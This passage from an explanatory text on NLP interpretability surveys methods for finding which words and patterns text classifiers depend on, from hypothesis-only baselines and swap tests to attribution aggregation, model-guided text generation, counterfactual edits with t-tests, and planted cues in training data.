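Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by editing premises so that the correct label changed, while leaving the hypotheses alone. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, which makes the pair a contradiction. The edited premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which makes it an entailment. A model given only the hypothesis would give both versions the same label.

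They edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. The full RoBERTa model averaged about 73% on the edited pairs, so it can't have been ignoring the premises in general:

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
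| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |

The low score of 42% may be due to details, such as "tall" or "sad", that workers added to make hypotheses neutral. If the model had learned to associate these words with the neutral class, it might have kept predicting "neutral" even after the edited premise confirmed the detail. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the figure comes from only 50 pairs.

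An n-gram model that saw both sentences scored 16% on the edited pairs, well below chance. This score exaggerates the model's weakness, because Srikanth and Rudinger had chosen pairs that either this model or the hypothesis-only model originally labelled correctly. Each edit changed the correct label, so if the n-gram model was right before an edit and kept its answer, it was wrong afterwards. The score does show that the edits hadn't introduced simple word clues to the new labels.

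Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only result is a warning that a full model might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that it is. This conclusion is more careful than the second half of their title, "but they don't". One model's results on one set of edits can't support such a general claim, and RoBERTa still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, examined more models and tasks, with mixed results. They replaced one part of each input with the corresponding part of a randomly chosen example. In an inference task, a random premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral. They measured how often a model's prediction changed when it had originally predicted another label.

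On RTE, a small inference dataset, the predictions of the trained text models changed in 97% to 100% of cases. On MNLI, a larger dataset with the same three labels as SNLI, they changed in only 47% to 82%. Models trained on MNLI hypotheses alone had reached 62% accuracy, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label, so the warning was justified in this case.

The results were different for SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about passages. Elazar and colleagues paired each question with an unrelated passage into which they had inserted a possible answer, and the best model scored 98.5%. When they swapped the inputs of models trained on the normal passages, the predictions changed at least about 98% of the time. These models therefore responded to the whole input, even though partial input was enough for a very high score.

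The swap test couldn't settle the argument about SNLI because many random SNLI pairs aren't neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 by hand and found that only 70% were. Many SNLI captions mention a man or a woman, and readers would assume the hypothesis is about the same person, so a random pair can easily be a contradiction.

A high score on the swap test also doesn't guarantee that a model uses both sentences carefully. A model that predicted entailment whenever the sentences shared many words would pass easily, because randomly paired sentences share few words.

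Two further results show that a model's accuracy reveals little about what it relies on. When Elazar and colleagues increased the number of labelled MNLI examples in GPT-3's prompt from none to nine, its accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the share of its predictions that changed after a swap fell from 93% to 62%. They also retrained T5-large on MNLI with added examples that paired hypotheses with random premises and were labelled neutral. The share of its predictions that changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 89.3%.

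## Lists read from the trained model

For a linear classifier, the simplest model-derived list ranks the features by their weights. For neural networks, researchers have to use more indirect methods.

### Weights and how often they apply

In *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier to judge whether two passages of medieval Latin have the same author. The passages were ten sentences long and came from five writers, including Dante and Boccaccio. The classifier's inputs were the differences between the two passages in the frequency of each of 1,000 character bigrams and trigrams. It was right about 84% of the time.

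The two largest weights in magnitude were −4.8 for "ae" and −4.0 for "ae" at the end of a word, so a large difference in either one counts strongly toward different authors. Setzu and colleagues suggest a good reason, which is that medieval writers were beginning to replace the old spelling "ae" with "e", and each writer's habit was probably fairly stable. The largest positive weight was only 0.19, for "gab", which has no obvious explanation.

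To check the ranking, they set the weights to zero one at a time, starting with the largest. The classifier became useless after very few removals, much sooner than when they removed features in random order. The classifier's constant of 2.29 probably explains part of this collapse, because it pushes nearly every pair toward "same author" once the large negative weights are gone.

The top features on the list were much less helpful for individual predictions. Setzu and colleagues examined four pairs of passages and found that many of the top positive features didn't occur at all, and that the values of the top negative features were high or low regardless of whether the two passages had the same author. They conclude that a few features are misleading because each prediction is the sum of small contributions from many features.

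A large weight also has no effect on texts that lack the feature. Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, studied this problem with a model that predicts interest in a luxury retailer from the websites people visit. It has several million features, one for each web address. For each person, the researchers looked for a smallest set of visits whose removal would change the prediction, a method that two of them had developed earlier for the words in documents. If f is the classifier and D the set of features present, the explanation is a set E that satisfies:

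f(D without E) ≠ f(D), and no smaller part of E has this effect

They then added up how often each website appeared in these sets. Ebay.com had only the 17th largest weight, but it came first in the new ranking because so many people visited it. A ranking based on Shapley values was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. When the model could use only the top features, the ranking by weight accounted for about half as many of the positive predictions as either of the other two rankings.

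For words, a simple correction is to multiply each weight by the share of texts that contain the word. A better one uses Shapley values. If a word with weight β occurs in a proportion p of texts, the average size of its contribution to a linear model's score is 2p(1 − p)|β|. For a naive Bayes model of the 2,000 film reviews used earlier, the results are:

| Word | Weight | Share of reviews | Weight × share | Average contribution |
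|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.50 | 3.2% | 0.080 | 0.155 |
| film | 0.18 | 55% | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Kubrickian | 1.10 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Both corrections move "Kubrickian" to the bottom, but they put different words first. Multiplying by the share overstates the importance of "film", because a word that appears in most reviews does little to distinguish one review from another.

### Averaging the explanations of single predictions

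A neural network has no single weight for "superb", but several methods can estimate how much the word contributed to one prediction. Integrated gradients starts from a blank text and changes it gradually into the real one. At each step, the method measures how sensitive the output F is to each of the numbers that represent the words:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the real text, b is the blank one, and t is the progress from one to the other. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over perhaps 50 steps, then adds up the results for each word.

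SHAP estimates Shapley values. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, give the formula, in which F is now the set of all features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. A text with 20 different words has about a million possible sets, so SHAP usually samples them.

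LIME deletes words from a text at random, records how the classifier responds, and fits a small linear model to the responses. According to *LIME-LLM* (2026), the weights w are those that minimize:

Σ π(xᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + Ω(w)

Each zᵢ records which words remain in the altered text xᵢ, π gives more weight to texts close to the original, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. Because the deletions are random, the scores can change from run to run. *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) describes increasing the number of altered texts until the scores stabilized, then finding the words that were most often influential for each class.

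Anchors doesn't use a sliding scale. A word is an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same while a language model replaces other words in the text:

Pr[ f(x) = f(d) | the word stays in place ] ≥ τ

Here d is the original text, x is an altered version, and τ is a threshold close to 1.

Turning any of these local results into a class list requires another formula, and Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, show how much the choice matters. Suppose a word is an anchor A⁺ times in the texts that the model assigned to a class, and appears there A⁻ times without being one. The researchers compared several scores, including the square root of A⁺ and the proportion A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻). They also proposed a probabilistic score, which, with the setting they used, ranks words by 2a − b. In this formula, a is the word's share of all anchors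 in the class and b is its share of all the other words. One of their classifiers separated spam from genuine reviews of toys, and these were the first words for the genuine class:

| Score | First five words |
|---|---|
| Square root of A⁺ | not, but, it, the, disappointment |
| A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻) | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains |
| Probabilistic score | not, but, disappointment, broke, small |

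The first score favors common words, which are sometimes anchors by accident, and the second favors words that occur only once or twice. Raw counts and PMI have the same biases, so using the model doesn't remove them.

To test the probabilistic list, Mor and colleagues added "It is just a small item" to spam reviews. The classifier's accuracy fell by 60 points, compared with 8 when they wrote "usual" instead of "small". This is strong evidence that the classifier reacts to "small", a word that few people would expect to indicate a genuine review.

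They also compared their probabilistic list with a predicted-label list, which ranked each word by the proportion of its texts that the model had put in the class. Deleting the top 20 words of the probabilistic list lowered the model's confidence more. But in this test nothing kept rare words from ranking high on the predicted-label list, and deleting words that hardly ever occur can't change the average much. A list ranked by z-statistic would have been a stronger baseline.

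### One hundred classifiers of web pages

In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) investigated how much such lists depend on chance differences in training. They used 38,760 English web texts in eight classes, including news and other narratives, opinion, how-to pages and song lyrics. The classifier was XLM-R, a neural network already trained on text in many languages.

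They repeated the following procedure 100 times. They divided the texts at random, trained the classifier on two-thirds of them, and ran it on the rest. For each text that it classified correctly and with enough confidence, they calculated integrated gradients and scaled the scores so that their squares added up to one. If the model had split a word into fragments, they gave it the highest of its fragments' scores. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words in each text and ranked the words of each class by their average score.

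Without further filtering, the top ten words for informational description were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". Nine of them were selected in only one of the 100 rounds, and "colin" was selected in three. Rönnqvist and colleagues therefore kept only words selected in more than 70% of the rounds. The first word to pass was "abstract", which ranked 45th before this filter. To collect 100 stable words for a class, they had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

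These figures show that averages from a single training run can be nearly worthless, but they reflect more than the model's instability. Each round explained only a third of the texts, so a word that occurs in one text could be selected in only about a third of the rounds, even if the model always relied on it. The filter therefore removes rare words as well as unstable ones. No word passed the filter for spoken texts, a class on which the classifier also did badly.

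Rönnqvist and colleagues published two other lists for the same texts. One is a training-label list based on TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a factor that is smaller for words found in many texts. The researchers averaged these values over each class. The other contains the largest weights of a linear classifier, again filtered for stability. The first five words for three of the classes were:

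| Class | From XLM-R | Linear classifier's weights | TF-IDF by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to | how, howto, diy, recipe, recipes | how, tips, add, step, your | using, add, information, start, keep |
| Narrative | bundesliga, afp, nba, ufc, blog | said, we, according, comments, says | team, week, game, against, says |
| Lyrics | lyrics, poem, written, sorry, lyricsmode | lyrics, comment, from, all, poem | lyrics, love, song, chorus, oh |

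The published lists give 15 words for each of the seven remaining classes, so XLM-R has 105 in total. Only 9 of these also appear in the TF-IDF list for the same class, and 25 appear in the linear classifier's list. For the narrative class, XLM-R's list shares no words with either of the others. The TF-IDF list shows that narratives mention teams and games, but not that names such as "bundesliga" and "nba" had high scores in XLM-R.

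Some of the difference is due to the formulas. TF-IDF averages describe what is common in a class without comparing it with the other classes. Only 30% of the top 100 TF-IDF words were unique to one class, compared with 83% for XLM-R. A training-label list that used log odds would probably have come closer.

The linear classifier was almost as accurate as XLM-R, with an F-measure of 65% against 68%, but its list contains many more ordinary words, such as "said" and "we". Rönnqvist and colleagues count their method's preference for content words as a strength, a criterion that suits describing types of text and favors plausible lists. The researchers also judged the lists by how distinctive the words were and how well they covered the texts in each class, and chose some of the method's settings to do well on these measures. None of these criteria tests whether XLM-R's predictions would change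 if the words were missing.

Even the stable words depend on the set-up. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021), an earlier version of the study, also used 100 rounds of training. Its top word for narratives was "newswire", which passed in every round but is missing from the 2022 version's top 15. For lyrics, the two versions share only 4 of their top 15 words.

A list averaged over 100 classifiers describes what this kind of training tends to produce. Someone explaining one classifier already in use may need the unstable words too, because that classifier could depend on a word that the other 99 ignore.

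### Training a simpler model on the predictions

Instead of averaging local explanations, a researcher can train a simple student model to imitate the classifier. The researcher collects texts, records the classifier's prediction f(x) for each one, and trains a model such as logistic regression on those predictions instead of the true labels. With g as the student and L as a measure of disagreement, the student's weights minimize:

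Σ L( f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ) ) + Ω(w)

The student's largest weights then form the list. This method uses the same information as a predicted-label list but can use it better. In the earlier example, where the classifier used only "wasted" but Seagal's name also ranked high, a student that received both words would put essentially all the weight on "wasted", because the name doesn't improve the prediction once "wasted" is included. But if "boring" appeared in exactly the same reviews as "wasted", the student's weights wouldn't show which word the classifier used.

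The list describes the student exactly, but how well it explains the classifier depends on how well the two models agree on new texts. The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Only 10% of the reviews in the example are negative, so a student that labeled every review positive would agree with the classifier 90% of the time.

The method suits language models available only through an interface. *Learning to Explain* (2025) asked four language models to classify texts by replying with a single letter or number, and collected 2,000 answers for each combination of model and dataset. Its student model compares a text with typical examples instead of counting words, but a word-based student could learn from the same answers. Researchers have also tested a list from a word-based student on users.

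Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026), in *ProToMEx*, fit a topic model to the predictions instead of a linear one. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. ProToMEx turns each case into an artificial document, in which the "words" are feature values and the predicted class. It repeats a value more often if the value is common among cases with that prediction. The explanation of a class consists of every topic k that gives the class label enough probability:

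φₖ(label) > ε

This can separate different reasons for the same prediction. A bank's model might reject some applicants for low income with high debt and others for an unstable work history. A single ranking would mix these reasons together. In artificial data that Georgara and colleagues built from known patterns, the topics' average similarity to those patterns was between 0.62 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

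ProToMEx was tested only on tabular data, such as loan applications and wine measurements, and not on texts. On lung cancer data, in about 80% of cases it missed three or more of the features that SHAP rated influential. Its topics also group whatever occurs together, so if someone applied the method to the film reviews, "Seagal" and "wasted" could easily end up in the same topic for the negative class. Logistic regression partly avoids this problem.

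### Generating texts with the classifier's help

All these methods need a collection of texts, and they can't detect a reaction to a word that the collection doesn't contain. Chaffin and Delaunay (2023), in *Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong*, propose a method called Therapy that doesn't need one. A language model writes the texts, and the classifier's scores steer it toward a chosen class c. The aim is to produce texts x in proportion to:

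p(x) × D(c | x)

The first factor is the language model's probability for the text, and the second is the classifier's probability for the class. At each step, a search program tries several continuations, scores the finished texts with the classifier, and adds the word that led to the highest score. After generating 3,000 texts per class, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the class from a text's words and used its weights as the list.

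They tested Therapy on two classifiers that were also logistic regressions, so the true weights were known. One sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted news into four subjects. The table gives the rank correlation between each list and the true weights. "Unguided" means the language model wrote freely and the classifier labelled the results afterwards, which amounts to training a student on generated texts. In the last column, SHAP explained the news classifier using Amazon reviews and the review classifier using news.

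| Class | SHAP | LIME | Therapy | Unguided | SHAP, unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Negative review | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| World news | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Sports news | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Business news | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Science and technology | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

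SHAP did best when it had suitable texts, but Therapy beat it when it didn't. The classifier's guidance made no difference for reviews and a large difference only for science and technology, so generating texts without it and training a student on them would have worked about as well in most cases. The comparison is also rough, because the reported significance levels imply that the correlations cover about 50 words per class for SHAP and LIME, but between about 100 and several hundred for Therapy.

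Therapy's lists depend on what the language model tends to write. Therapy's top words for positive reviews began with "great", "love" and "good", but also included "years" and "people". Some of the sample "reviews" read like internet forum posts. The first five words for world news were "people", "man", "country", "city" and "party".

The results also show how much attribution methods can disagree. SHAP and LIME explained the same classifier using the same texts, but for sports news, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the classifier's weights and LIME's had 0.16. This was an easy case because a linear classifier has no interactions between words. Even a perfect measure of importance wouldn't match the weights exactly, because it would also depend on how often each word occurs, but that can hardly explain the gap between the two methods. For a neural network, nobody knows the right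 ranking in advance, so some researchers plant a cue that they know the model uses.

### Context and word order

A class list leaves out the sentences in which the words appeared. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to tell whether speeches in the Swedish parliament came from the Social Democrats or the Moderates. It was right 78% of the time, while two people who tried 100 of the speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time. The researchers ran LIME on 2,000 other speeches, took the top ten words from each speech the model classified correctly, and made a list for each party.

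In an ordering that puts specialized political terms first, "budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) ranked first for the Social Democrats and second for the Moderates. Saynova and colleagues think the parties mention the bill in different contexts, which a list of single words can't show. When they ranked words by average LIME score instead, "left-wing government" (one word in Swedish) was first for the Moderates and "moderate-led" was second for the Social Democrats. Each party presumably uses these words to criticize the other, but someone unfamiliar with Swedish politics could think each party was describing itself. To help readers interpret the words, the researchers also print up to 20 words on either side of each use.

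Interactions between words disappear in a similar way. If a classifier handles negation correctly, "not" contributes to a negative prediction in "not good" and to a positive one in "not bad". Its contributions could cancel out when averaged over both kinds of review. If each class had its own list, both lists would include "not" without showing which words it was next to.

Scoring phrases instead of single words preserves some of the word order. Zhao and colleagues used a type of neural network whose filters each pick out one run of up to three words, so SHAP can score the runs. The researchers merge overlapping runs and add their scores. In their example, "called the customer" (0.5) and "customer service" (1.2) become "called the customer service" (1.7). This works because of the network's design, whereas in the transformers that most current classifiers use, any word can affect the processing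 of any other. Berman, Merritt and colleagues report in *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) that existing methods tend to highlight scattered fragments or give low scores to many fragments.

Other researchers replace words with concepts, which are recurring patterns in a network's activations. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) describes a news text that activated two concepts associated with sport. The string "(AFP) AFP", from the name of a news agency, also strongly activated a concept associated with world events. A word list might include "AFP" under world news, but it wouldn't show that this cue competed with evidence for sport in the same text.

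However, concepts need names, and the names can be vaguer than words. In an example from *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, one concept for sports news is named "Concise patterns: factual summaries with focus on specific event outcomes." A developer could test the word "bundesliga" much more easily than this concept, by deleting it from an article and seeing whether the prediction changes.

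## Experiments that edit texts or plant cues

Deleting "bundesliga" from an article and running the classifier again is an intervention. The researcher changes one feature, keeps the rest of the text as it was, and measures how the output moves. For an original text x and an edited version x′, the effect on the model's probability for a class is:

Δp = p(class | x′) − p(class | x)

The invented reviews with Steven Seagal's name showed that word counts can't replace this measurement. The hard part is keeping the rest of the text unchanged. Deletions can damage a text, and a replacement word may have its own effect.

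### Words on their own

Gardner and colleagues avoided this difficulty by leaving out the rest of the text. They tested whether models respond to words with high z-statistics in the training data, including very common ones such as "for" and "there". They gave a trained neural network each word twice, once as the whole premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the whole hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities for the word's class. Within each class, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest.

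On SNLI, the high-scoring words made their class more probable by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much training data.

Other words can't explain these gaps, because each input was a single word. But each figure is an average over 50 words, so it can't confirm any single entry on a list. Gardner and colleagues also warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a model may treat the same words differently in context. For example, a model could favor contradiction when given only "nobody" but still interpret the word correctly when given a full premise. They used single words because swapping words inside real sentences would have produced mostly nonsense.

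### From candidate patterns to edited texts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) edits whole texts instead. The method builds a list of patterns associated with each class, then tests whether a particular model uses them. The paper mainly applies it to BERT and RoBERTa, two neural networks of similar design, after training on MNLI.

The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and suggests up to five patterns per batch. Each suggestion includes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern can therefore be a word, a group of words, or something that no word list could contain, such as a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as its premise. For MNLI, GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns, and 172 remained after duplicates and those with faulty code were removed.

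A statistical filter then calculates each pattern's odds ratio, which is the odds of the class among examples with the pattern divided by the odds among examples without it. It uses 70% of the examples and keeps patterns with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 that pass a significance test, corrected for the number of tests. They must pass again on the other 30%, which removes many flukes. The program ranks the survivors by a combination of odds ratio, the share of the class they cover, and the share of their examples that belong to the class, and keeps the top ten. At this stage, the result is still a training-label list.

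The next step screens each pattern on examples that contain it but belong to another class, such as neutral pairs with "never" in the hypothesis. The pattern passes if the model wrongly predicts contradiction for these pairs more often than for pairs without the pattern.

For the patterns that pass, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, with instructions not to simply swap in a synonym. The pattern's code then checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without being shown the correct label. If the rewrite fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

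In one example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis contradicts this, "because no one knows this construction style". The rewritten hypothesis is that the temples can't use the form because the style "is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, but the rewrite removes "neither" and "no" from the hypothesis and two uses of "all" from the premise.

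The last step is a paired t-test on the changes in probability:

t = (average Δp) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of edited texts and s is the standard deviation of their Δp values. Comparing each text with its own edited version removes most of the variation between texts. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the probability of its class drops by more than 3 points on average and the drop is significant at the 0.01 level.

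### What the edits confirmed

The table describes each of the ten MNLI patterns by what its code checks. The drop is how much BERT's probability for the class falls, on average, after the edits.

| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Drop (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence in common | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | both |
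| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | both |
| Absolutes in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
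| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. No list based on training labels could show this difference. The screening step did not show it either, since all ten patterns passed for both models, even though the step used each model's own mistakes.

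Ravuru and Srivastava describe RoBERTa as immune to the three patterns confirmed only for BERT. They have good evidence of this for "no" or "none" after "there" or "is", where the t-statistic in a representative training run was −0.11. For the other two patterns, the p-values were 0.10 and 0.17, with 75 and 47 edited texts, so a small effect remains possible.

The experiment did not confirm that the models use the last pattern, but it was too small to show that they don't. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this pattern, which has the highest odds ratio in the table, as a case where a strong association in the data didn't lead to use by the model. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, however, and the test had only 27 edited texts. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than its drop for two of the patterns that passed. The reported power is 0.34, so the test would miss an effect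 of this size about two times in three. That figure fits a significance level of 0.05, but the method uses 0.01, where the power would be closer to 0.15 and a reliable test would need about 120 texts.

Some of the nine patterns also overlap. Three measure word overlap in slightly different ways, and any hypothesis with "no" or "none" also counts as containing negation. The Nepal edit removed four patterns at once. Since the rewrites target overlapping patterns together, Ravuru and Srivastava treat each drop as an upper limit on what the pattern contributes alone.

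### What else an edit changes

A rewrite that is supposed to preserve the label may change it. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 45 of the 50 from MNLI kept their label under a strict reading. In some of the other five, the rewrite had softened a claim, for instance from "never" to "rarely". A good model should respond to such a change, and the test would count the response as use of the pattern. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model's probability of contradiction fell by 70 points each time, the average would drop by 7 points even if the model ignored the pattern, which is about the size of the smallest confirmed effects.

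For the three patterns confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's results make it less likely that BERT's probabilities dropped because the edits changed the correct label. Both models received the same edits, so if many of them had changed the correct label, RoBERTa's probabilities should have dropped too.

Rewording can also change a model's output when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions and changed the patient's gender in each. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases, but it also changed in 14.1% of cases when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. Most of the apparent gender bias was therefore probably a reaction to any change of wording.

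Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase of about the same size, because larger paraphrases change more of a model's answers. When one model was asked whether a patient could manage at home, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues applied this comparison to an earlier medical study, and only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the paraphrase's.

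Comparing edits with paraphrases can reveal real effects. Editing the patient's gender changed a model's answer about whether the patient was male 87% of the time, far more often than paraphrasing did. In another test, changing a biography from male to female lowered a model's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but rarely changed its answer because the scores were usually far from the decision boundary. A null result should still be interpreted cautiously, because a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning and make the standard of comparison too high.

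Ravuru and Srivastava report no paraphrase control. One would be particularly useful for BERT, because the edited texts came from its training data. A model may be unusually confident about labelled sentences it was trained on, and any rewrite could reduce that confidence. Paraphrases that kept the negation or word overlap would measure that reduction.

Other researchers try to make the edits narrower. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model must leave the rest of the text unchanged, including awkward phrasing, and may declare an edit infeasible. Another model judges each rewrite, and a program rejects any that is less than 0.75 or more than 1.3 times as long as the original. These rules should reduce side effects, but measuring those that remain still requires a control.

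### Why sentiment words seemed to have no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested a BERT model on two film-review datasets, IMDb and the single-sentence SST-2. The statistical filter selected patterns such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Eight IMDb patterns and five SST-2 patterns appeared in enough texts to test. None met the criteria for use, and the average drops were only 0.67 points on IMDb and 0.26 on SST-2.

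They conclude in an appendix that the models have learned to ignore these associations. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the edits had to preserve the label. A favorable review that loses "superb" must remain favorable, so the edited version must express the praise another way. An accurate classifier should then still predict "positive", even if its original prediction depended mainly on "superb".

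The reviewer's audit didn't cover the sentiment edits, so nobody has confirmed how well they kept the original opinion. The small drops suggest that most of them did, since a review that had lost its praise would probably have scored lower. If so, the model can recognise a favorable review without these particular words, but the result doesn't show what the model does with them when they are present.

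Keeping the label after an edit makes more sense for MNLI, because a pair can remain a contradiction without containing "no", and a good model should compare the two sentences in either version. It is much harder to remove the words that express praise from a text without also removing the praise.

Measuring changes in probability also hides a word's effect when the text contains plenty of other evidence. In the earlier naive Bayes example, "superb" had a weight of 2.50. Suppose a long, enthusiastic review has a total score of 6, or a probability of 99.8%. Deleting "superb" lowers the score to 3.5 and the probability to 97.1%. This drop of 2.7 percentage points falls below a 3-point threshold, so the word would be classified as unused even though the model uses it. The change in log-odds would be 2.5 whatever else the review contained. IMDb reviews average 231 words, so this problem could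 easily have affected the test.

Another experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava also fits poorly with the idea that BERT ignored the words. They used a method called LEACE to erase information about the eight IMDb patterns from the model's internal representation, and accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. They attribute the fall to the loss of sentiment information in general. That is plausible, but it means the model relied on information closely tied to these words.

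### Identity groups missing from a word list

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Its makers also marked which comments mention any of eight identity groups, because a classifier may learn to treat such a mention as a sign of toxicity. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by PMI, the top ten were all insults and none named an identity group, so a reader of the list would think the classifier was reacting to the right words.

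Six of the ten patterns from their method contain identity terms, covering Christians, Muslims, other religions, Black people, white people and LGBTQ people, but not men or women. The advantage probably comes partly from grouping words. One pattern covers a set of religious terms, each of which might be too weakly associated with toxicity to rank near the top by itself. A PMI list of several hundred words might have included some of them, but a reader would have to notice them among the insults.

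After the edits, BERT's probability of toxicity fell by 43 points for religious terms and by 67 points for insults such as "idiot". The first figure probably overstates the effect of religious terms alone, because a comment that attacks a religious group may also contain insults, and the edit would remove both. In a stricter version, GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT, including all six with identity terms, which is good evidence that the model reacts to those terms.

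Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to correct the model. They retrained its last layer on data balanced for each pattern and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label. This accuracy rose from 59% to 72%, compared with 65% when they balanced the data using the PMI words. But with a different correction method, the less informative PMI words did better, at 69% against 66%.

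The method can test only patterns that GPT-4o suggests and that a line of code can detect, which rules out most differences of topic and style.

### Planting a cue

Researchers edit texts to test whether a classifier relies on a feature they already suspect. Attribution methods such as LIME and integrated gradients are meant to find these candidate features. To check whether they do, some researchers plant a cue in the training data and make sure that the model depends on it.

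In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted a cue in 12,000 beer reviews. They first replaced the real labels with random ones, so nothing in the original text could predict them. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews newly labelled "positive" and to "a" in those labelled "negative". The model classified over 97% of 1,000 test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles.

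They compared this known answer with the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. Some researchers treat these weights as a measure of importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than an even spread would give them. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%. A list based on average attention per word would give almost no hint of what the model was doing.

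By contrast, a list computed from the training labels would rank "the" and "a" at the top for the two classes, unless they had been removed as stop words. The list would be right because the random labels left the model no other association to learn, whereas real data usually contain more than one useful cue.

The experiment also shows a problem with making a list for every class. A model could solve this task by labeling a review positive if it contains "the" and negative otherwise. No word would then count toward the negative class, but a program that prints 25 words per class would still print 25 for it. Zhou and colleagues allow for such a model by accepting attention to any article as correct, whatever the review's class.

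They also tested rationale models, which select words from a text and base the prediction only on those. In the simple version, nearly all these models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. One type of rationale model missed some of these useful articles and selected useless ones from the other half. A rationale shows which words the classifier received, but the classifier may ignore some of them.

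### Attribution methods on planted tokens

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added sentences or reviews to real datasets, making each about 20% larger. They put tokens that didn't occur in the original data into the added texts and labeled these texts according to the tokens. The original texts kept their labels, so the model also had to learn the real task.

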